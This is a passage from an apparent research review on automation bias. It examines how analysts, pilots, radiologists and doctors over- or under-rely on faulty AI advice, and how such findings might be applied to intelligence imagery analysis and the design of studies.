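An edit trace alone would have made the analysts look more compliant than they were. In the 34 reports where they deleted the recommended action, the median similarity between the draft and the final text was 94%. Even reports they wrote from scratch were around 50% similar to the draft, because both mentioned the same addresses and alerts.

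Most of the centre's analysts were students who worked there for 10 to 20 hours a week. They had at least six months' experience, handled live alerts and were responsible for their decisions. For a study of that centre, they were therefore actual analysts, although they would have been substitutes in a laboratory study.

Their experience also affected how they used the AI. The AI labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a kind of connection that looks suspicious on its own but is normal at a university where students run their own devices. An online worker looking at the same screen would not have known that. Nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so it is unknown whether the analysts were always right. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the assistant, and three people handled 100 of the 108, so the percentages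 mostly describe how those three used it on alerts they selected.

### Why stand-ins and analysts differ

Researchers can reproduce some of the differences between analysts and other people, at least in part.

| Cause | What researchers can reproduce with stand-ins | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Skill at one narrow task, through practice | Years of cases and knowledge of a particular place |
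| Selection | A similar mix of ages, education and test scores | Whatever leads people to become analysts and agencies to hire them |
| Training | The agency's course on the tool | Professional habits built up over a career |
| Stakes | Points lost for a missed launcher | A real attack that follows from a missed launcher |
| Incentives | Pay for accuracy or speed | Promotion and professional reputation |
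| Accountability | Having to justify an answer to a reviewer | A supervisor who will remember the mistake next year |
| Familiarity with the tool | Several practice sessions | Months of daily use |

Expertise can change a reliance score even when two groups treat advice in the same way. Suppose analysts identify 80% of difficult vehicles correctly without help and online workers identify 50%. The software mislabels all of these vehicles, and both groups give up 30% of their right answers when it contradicts them. The analysts end up with the software's wrong answer on 44% of the vehicles (the 20% they already had wrong, plus 30% of the other 80%), and the online workers on 65%. A study should therefore measure how well its stand-ins do without advice and report relative self-reliance (RSR), the share of initially right answers that people keep when the advice is wrong, which is 70% for both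 groups here.

Selection occurs when an agency decides whom to hire, when an analyst decides whether to answer the researchers' email, and when some of those who start don't finish. Adjusting statistically for age and sex would not have removed every difference between Logg and colleagues' two groups, because people who answer a survey from a work email list may also differ in ways nobody measured.

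**Training** is the easiest to supply when it is short. Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of officials about two minutes of reading on how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who took the survey without the reading (lower scores are better). Researchers can give stand-ins the same reading, but not the experience of having their drafts corrected for ten years.

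**Stakes, incentives and accountability** are easy to confuse because all three give people a reason to be careful. A researcher can separate them by paying one group for accuracy, telling another that it must defend its answers, and doing neither for a third. If online workers check more labels when they have to defend their answers, accountability is worth recording in studies of analysts too. When a study compares online workers with professionals, their incentives should at least match. Logg and colleagues entered the online workers in a raffle for $10 but the professionals in one for an iPad.

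Analysts take time to become familiar with a tool. The crime analysts rated theirs more highly with each session, though it hadn't changed. At the security centre, analysts hardly used the AI assistant in the first four weeks but gave it almost half of all alerts in the last four, partly because Banstola and colleagues had added screenshots of its sources. By then, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A one-hour experiment with newcomers would not have shown the early reluctance or the later dependence.

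### Choosing a sample to fit the claim

Researchers should write down the claim they hope to publish before they recruit anyone. They would need different participants to show that display B causes fewer mistakes than display A, that warnings reduce overreliance, or that analysts in a particular office miss 40% of the software's errors.

**Comparing interfaces.** Stand-ins are most useful for finding faults that would affect anybody. Suppose an agency has six designs for showing the launcher software's confidence. Testing them on a few hundred online workers can reveal that people misread one design and overlook the warning on another. Analysts then need to test only the best two. The method is riskier for displays that require specialist knowledge, so analysts should test those from the start. Online workers might do badly with a radar image that an imagery analyst would find valuable, and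 the agency would discard a good design.

Before researchers assume that an effect found in a substitute group will have the same direction in analysts, they need a reason to think it depends on something both groups share. Both groups probably share a difficulty reading small print. They may not respond in the same way to the source of advice, since the professionals studied by Logg and colleagues ignored a label that influenced online workers, and the West Point cadets responded to one that the public ignored. If the effect depends on military knowledge, people close to the profession, like the soldier-students in Munich, are a better choice than the public.

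Researchers can then check the result on a small group of analysts. Suppose a warning reduces overreliance among 300 online workers from 50% to 40%. The researchers test 20 analysts, each on 20 wrong labels with the warning and 20 without, and find the same drop. The margin of error is about 7 points, or more if the warning affects some analysts much more than others. With a 7-point margin, the true drop could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points, so the researchers can say that the warning helps analysts but not that it helps them as much as it helps online workers. If the analysts show no clear effect, the researchers should limit their claim to online workers.

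To measure the error rate in a working unit, researchers need to test people from that unit, using its own software on the kind of material they normally receive. Even analysts from another agency are stand-ins. Researchers also can't test the public and apply a standard correction, because comparisons between professionals and other groups have so far produced inconsistent results. Professionals took less advice than online workers in one study, were more biased than students in another, and were about as overconfident as online workers in a third.

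Within the unit, analysts who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Suppose an office has 40 analysts, and the 12 who volunteer miss 30% of seeded errors. If the other 28 would have missed 60%, the office's true rate is 51%. Researchers can reduce this problem by inviting a random selection and reporting how many refused. They can also give analysts a reason to take part. Friedman got more than 90% of most groups to participate by making the survey part of their course and giving everyone feedback on their own judgment.

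Researchers need to select the images as carefully as the participants. If analysts can choose which images to run through the software, they may examine the hardest ones without it, and the study will measure their error rate only on the rest. Researchers should draw the images at random from the unit's ordinary work, or at least record which ones the analysts held back.

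## Applying findings from medicine and aviation to analysts

Doctors and pilots resemble analysts more than most online workers do. They train for years and take advice from machines, and people can die when they make mistakes. Researchers have also run many more experiments that give faulty advice to doctors and pilots than to analysts, so an agency may want to use those results. Some general findings probably apply to analysts, such as the finding that experts also follow wrong advice, but the error rates probably don't, because they vary widely even among radiologists.

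### Students and pilots in the 1990s

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from experiments that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran with NASA's support. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, describes one with 80 undergraduates in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

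The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Even so, students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. This benefit depended on the error rate the researchers chose. If students had behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20% of events.

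In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner, being told that they must verify the aid's instructions, and seeing the word "Verify" added to each instruction made no significant difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

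Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). During a simulated fire, 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down the wrong engine. But 25% of those using a traditional checklist also shut down the wrong engine, so the automated checklist probably raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points.

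In a later experiment, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots on simulated flights where they could make both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the researchers reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. When the display gave a false fire warning, virtually all of them shut down the engine. Some may have been cautious rather than careless, since an airliner can fly with one engine off and ignoring a real fire could be fatal.

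Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this correlation doesn't show that an agency could produce the same behaviour by putting analysts' names on their reports.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found automation bias in people doing a single task, particularly in medicine. Researchers at the time thought of it mainly as a problem for people doing several tasks at once, as pilots do. The finding makes it more likely that an imagery analyst who studies one picture at a time is also at risk.

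### Radiologists given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
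|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right on fewer than half of the mammograms that came with wrong ratings. But the table has no results for radiologists working without advice, so it doesn't show how much right or wrong advice changed their accuracy. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 65% of the time alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 45 points and right advice raised it by about 15.

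*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. It also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because no real AI produced the ratings.

A newer study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, included a comparison with no advice. It tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% without the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026).

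When the AI missed a cancer, readers' eye movements changed very little. They fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Many may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. If analysts do the same, a record showing that they opened an image would not prove that they had judged it independently.

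Surprisingly, readers did better when the AI wrongly marked healthy tissue as suspicious. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases, up from 21% without the AI. Each mark came with a score, and a low score may have reassured readers about tissue they would otherwise have worried about. They had also seen the cases before, though six weeks earlier. An agency that looked only at false alarms might conclude that its software made people more careful, and overlook the harm when the software fails to flag something.

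Experience has no consistent effect either. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI's findings. When the AI falsely reported aneurysms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers considered unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but these very experienced readers differed greatly from the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study.

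*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) found that years of experience did not reliably predict how AI help affected 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in the 1998 experiment were more prone to omission errors. An agency therefore has no good reason to assume that its senior analysts need less protection than its trainees.

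Remedies are just as hard to transfer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues changed 30% of an AI's ratings by one category. Six breast radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered ratings when they saw the AI's rating before making their own judgment. They followed 17.8% when they had heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But they used the heatmaps in their last session, after reading the same 200 examinations twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

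In the same experiment, radiologists who gave their own rating first still changed it to match the altered one in 33.9% of cases. Asking for a first answer had reduced overreliance among Buçinca and colleagues' online participants, but it seems to have had little effect on the radiologists.

### Doctors given faulty language-model advice

A language model can supply a whole argument rather than a short label or rating. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly selected half of the doctors and inserted errors into the recommendations they received for three of the cases.

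Doctors with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. This average includes three cases where both groups received the same advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the difference on those was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the difference on those three cases may have been around 40 points among doctors who did.

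The comparison group received correct advice, which may have helped those doctors and accounted for some of the difference. Because every doctor in the trial had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced automation bias. It does show that doctors who have taken such a course can still be vulnerable to this bias when they can choose whether to use AI.

An experiment from September 2026 shows why a group without advice matters. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half, chosen at random.

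When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases. This figure alone overstates their overreliance, because the AI and the doctors tended to make the same mistakes, and doctors who could not see the suggestion gave the same diagnosis in 38.8% of cases. By the earlier formula for inferred acceptance, the doctors accepted about 28% of the wrong suggestions they would otherwise have disagreed with. That estimate is uncertain because the difference between 38.8% and 55.8% was not statistically significant.

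The AI also helped doctors, who listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, neither group could use reference books or other outside sources, which probably made the AI look more useful than it would be in a clinic. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

The form of the advice may matter as much as the doctor's profession. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to receive either no advice or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes instead of inventing any.

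| GPT-4's output | Cases in which its first diagnosis was wrong | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 25–31% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 7 of 20 | 63–80% |

The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. Radiologists who saw a ranked list followed the wrong first diagnosis most often, although a list might be expected to make people consider alternatives. The list may have given the impression that GPT-4 had compared the diagnoses fairly and put the best one first. But GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in each format, so some of its wrong diagnoses may simply have been more believable. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, 12.2 points above those without advice, but they followed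 wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis.

Doctors can also reject too much AI advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in working clinics, where an AI warned clinicians when something in their notes looked wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these warnings and rated about 92% of the AI's outputs definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Teaching staff in those clinics to distrust the AI might have led them to reject more good advice.

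The models in the three diagnostic experiments are much older than today's best models. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on the same cases, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for people to recognise. The experiments cannot show which effect would matter more.

### How the settings differ

| Feature | Airline cockpit | Radiology and diagnosis | Intelligence analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
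| Feedback | Usually fast and clear, from the aircraft's response | A test or the patient's progress, after hours or years | Often late, ambiguous or absent |
| Right answer | An engine is on fire or it is not | Usually exists, though specialists may disagree | Exists for a vehicle, but may never emerge for a leader's intentions |
| How often the target occurs | Engine fires are very rare | Cancer is rare in screening but commoner in patients with symptoms | Launchers are rare in a wide search but common at a missile base |
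| Cost of checking | A glance at other instruments | A second look or another test | Minutes with old images, or days for new ones |
| Time pressure | Seconds in an emergency | Minutes per case, often with a queue | Minutes for a warning, weeks for an assessment |
| Deliberate deception | Very rare | Rare | Common, through decoys, false messages and planted sources |
| Review by colleagues | A second pilot in the cockpit | A second reader in some screening programmes | Several reviewers for a major report, perhaps none for a label |
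| Personal accountability | Recorded flights and accident investigations | Named doctors, who may face a lawsuit | Supervisors may know who made a mistake, but outsiders seldom do |

The best argument for applying the medical and aviation findings to analysts is that students, pilots and doctors make the same kind of mistake, with both simple alarms and written arguments. Attention is limited in every profession, and checking takes effort. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two explanations of automation bias, that people use the machine's answer as a shortcut and that they trust the machine too much. Neither explanation is specific to hospitals or aircraft.

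People with the same tendencies can behave differently in different institutions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare two American missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. They conclude that the Army's organisation favoured the machine's judgment and the Navy's favoured the human's, so similar technology led to different kinds of mistakes. Two intelligence agencies could buy the same software and get different results because only one requires analysts to justify every disagreement with it.

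Medical researchers are cautious about extending such findings even within medicine. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for people who perform ultrasound scans, notes that the experimental evidence comes from mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology. No comparable experiment has given ultrasound operators deliberately wrong advice during a live scan, so the review describes its conclusions as extrapolations. Applying the same evidence to intelligence analysts is a larger extrapolation, because their work is less like reading mammograms than ultrasound scanning is.

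Deception is the most important difference in the table. In Dratsch's experiment, the AI's rating was wrong but the mammogram was genuine, so a radiologist who examined it carefully could find the mistake. A decoy launcher is built to mislead, and a good one can fool both the software and the analyst. She may look at the image for ten minutes and become more confident in the wrong label. To catch the mistake, she needs a different kind of evidence, such as a radar image or a record of the vehicle's movements.

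### Finding objects in imagery

Reading mammograms is the task in medicine and aviation most like searching for launchers. In both, a trained person looks for something small in a complicated image, software marks likely places, and there is a correct answer.

An agency can reasonably expect experienced imagery analysts to follow some wrong labels. It should also expect them to be influenced when the software marks nothing, since the British screening readers missed more cancers in such cases. A study should therefore include launchers that the software misses as well as crane trucks that it mislabels. The effort of checking probably matters too, but mammogram studies are weak evidence for this because the radiologist already has the whole image, whereas an analyst may have to open another system to see last month's image of the base.

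Analysts may miss launchers at a different rate than the screening readers missed cancers, because 40 of the readers' 60 cases contained cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. An agency also cannot assume that its veterans will resist wrong labels twice as well as its beginners, or that heatmaps will halve the number of wrong labels analysts accept. A heatmap over the wheels of a decoy might even make the wrong label more convincing.

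### Monitoring alerts

An analyst who watches for signs of a missile launch has a job more like a pilot's. She monitors several sources while software looks for unusual activity, and she may have to act within minutes.

Skitka's experiment with students is a reason to test how analysts perform when the software fails to raise an alert. It also casts doubt on two simple remedies, reminding people to verify and having a second person watch the same screen. The experiment is a weak test of the second remedy because the students in the co-pilot's seat also had to solve 75 multiplication problems. A colleague who examines the evidence without seeing the software's alert might do much better.

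The nearly universal response to the false engine fire is a poor guide to how often analysts would pass on a false launch warning. Pilots practise for engine fires and can shut down an engine at fairly low risk. An analyst may know that reporting a launch could start a military response, or that failing to report one could leave people no time to shelter. Her agency's rules about whom to tell, and how certain she must be before telling them, will also affect what she does.

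An analyst may also receive so many false alerts that she begins to ignore them. Studies should measure this, since the clinicians followed only a fifth of warnings in full and hospital doctors keep drug alerts open only briefly. We can't tell from either finding how many good alerts an analyst would dismiss. The clinicians could see the patient and ask questions, while she may have only a blurred image and a message that somebody might have planted.

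Time pressure also affects what counts as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who have no realistic chance to check a recommendation are not showing automation bias, and they apply this argument to officers who reportedly approved Lavender's targets in seconds. If an agency gives analysts five seconds for a check that takes two minutes, their acceptance of wrong alerts mostly reflects the agency's procedures. A study should first confirm that a careful analyst could do the check in the time allowed.

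### Writing a strategic assessment

Deciding why a foreign leader has moved a missile brigade is unlike reading a mammogram or responding to an alarm. The evidence comes from many sources, some of which may be deceptive, and the analyst may never learn the right answer.

The trial with doctors in Pakistan is the closest of these experiments to analysts' work, because graders scored the doctors' evidence for and against each diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. Analysts might also adopt a faulty argument from an AI, even after training and when nobody has told them to use the AI. A ranked list of explanations for the brigade's move might draw too much attention to the first one, as the ranked diagnoses may have done. Both possibilities are worth testing, but the doctors had about 12 minutes per case and each case had a known correct diagnosis, while an analyst may spend weeks on an assessment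 that several colleagues then challenge.

Analysts may also rely too little on AI, since the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment gave little weight to any advice. An agency can't apply overreliance or underreliance rates from medicine to analysts' work, because it often can't tell which of the AI's judgments were wrong. It can instead measure reliance by randomly varying the advice or by planting factual errors in an AI's summary of the evidence.

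In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors examined breast images alongside an AI's interpretation and risk estimate, which were sometimes wrong. The researchers scored each trainee's classification of the image separately from their recommendation for the patient, and counted automation bias if either matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Researchers studying analysts should likewise record the explanation an analyst accepts separately from the action she recommends, because she might reject an AI's explanation of the brigade's move but keep its recommendation to raise the alert level.

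Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at contradictory evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. Putting an intercepted message one click away may help an analyst who had not read it, but it will not help one who read it and assumed the AI was right.

### How a borrowed error rate can mislead

Suppose an agency reads that radiologists followed 36% of wrong ratings in Pesapane's experiment and assumes that its analysts will accept 36% of the launcher software's wrong labels. The agency plans to use the software on 10,000 images. For simplicity, suppose also that analysts accept every right label and correct every wrong label they reject.

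| | Half the vehicles are launchers, software 90% accurate | Half are launchers, software 98% accurate | 1% are launchers, software 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 360 | 72 | 360 |
| Launchers missed | 180 | 36 | 4 |
| False reports of launchers | 180 | 36 | 356 |
| Correct reports of launchers | 4,820 | 4,964 | 96 |
| Share of launcher reports that are false | 3.6% | 0.7% | 79% |

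The analysts accept the same share of wrong labels in every column. Improving the software from 90% to 98% accuracy cuts the number of mistakes by four fifths. Making launchers rare leaves the total at 360, but most of the mistakes are now other vehicles reported as launchers, because the software has 9,900 of them to label. A commander could trust a report of a launcher in the first column, but most such reports in the last column would be wrong.

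The 36% would probably change too. Half of the examinations in Pesapane's experiment showed cancer, and the researchers said their results were not an estimate of how often radiologists follow wrong advice in practice. Analysts who seldom see launchers may doubt a launcher label but readily believe that a vehicle is something else. If they accepted 10% of the false launcher labels and 70% of the wrong labels on real launchers, they would miss seven launchers instead of four and make 99 false reports instead of 356. Just over half of their launcher reports would then be false. An agency needs to measure the two kinds of mistake separately on its own material, because a single rate borrowed from another field cannot show how they differ.

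### What a bridging study would hold constant

Researchers could find out how far results from radiologists apply to imagery analysts by testing both groups in the same experiment. Each group would judge images from its own work, plus a shared set that requires neither medical nor military knowledge, such as photographs of machine parts with small cracks. Any difference between the groups on the shared set would have to come from the people, including their training and how their employers selected them. If the groups behaved alike on the shared set but differently on their own images, the images would be the more likely cause.

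For this to work, the researchers would need to hold the other conditions constant:

- **The advice** should be right equally often for both groups, with the same mix of misses and false alarms, the same format and the same description of the tool. If one group begins with ten correct answers, as Dratsch's radiologists did, the other should too.
- **The images** should contain a target equally often and be equally difficult. A pilot could select images on which each group is right about 75% of the time without help.
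- **Checking** should take the same effort. If a radiologist can see an earlier scan with one click, an analyst should be able to open an earlier satellite image with one click and have as long to study it.
- **The scoring** should use the same definitions and include a condition without advice. Both groups should receive the same feedback and expect the same review of their answers.

Researchers could then change one condition at a time to make the task more like intelligence work. They might increase the time it takes to check from five seconds to two minutes, or reduce the share of images with a target from one in two to one in 20. They should add decoys last and include a separate condition with decoys but no advice, because decoys may fool analysts who never see the software's label.
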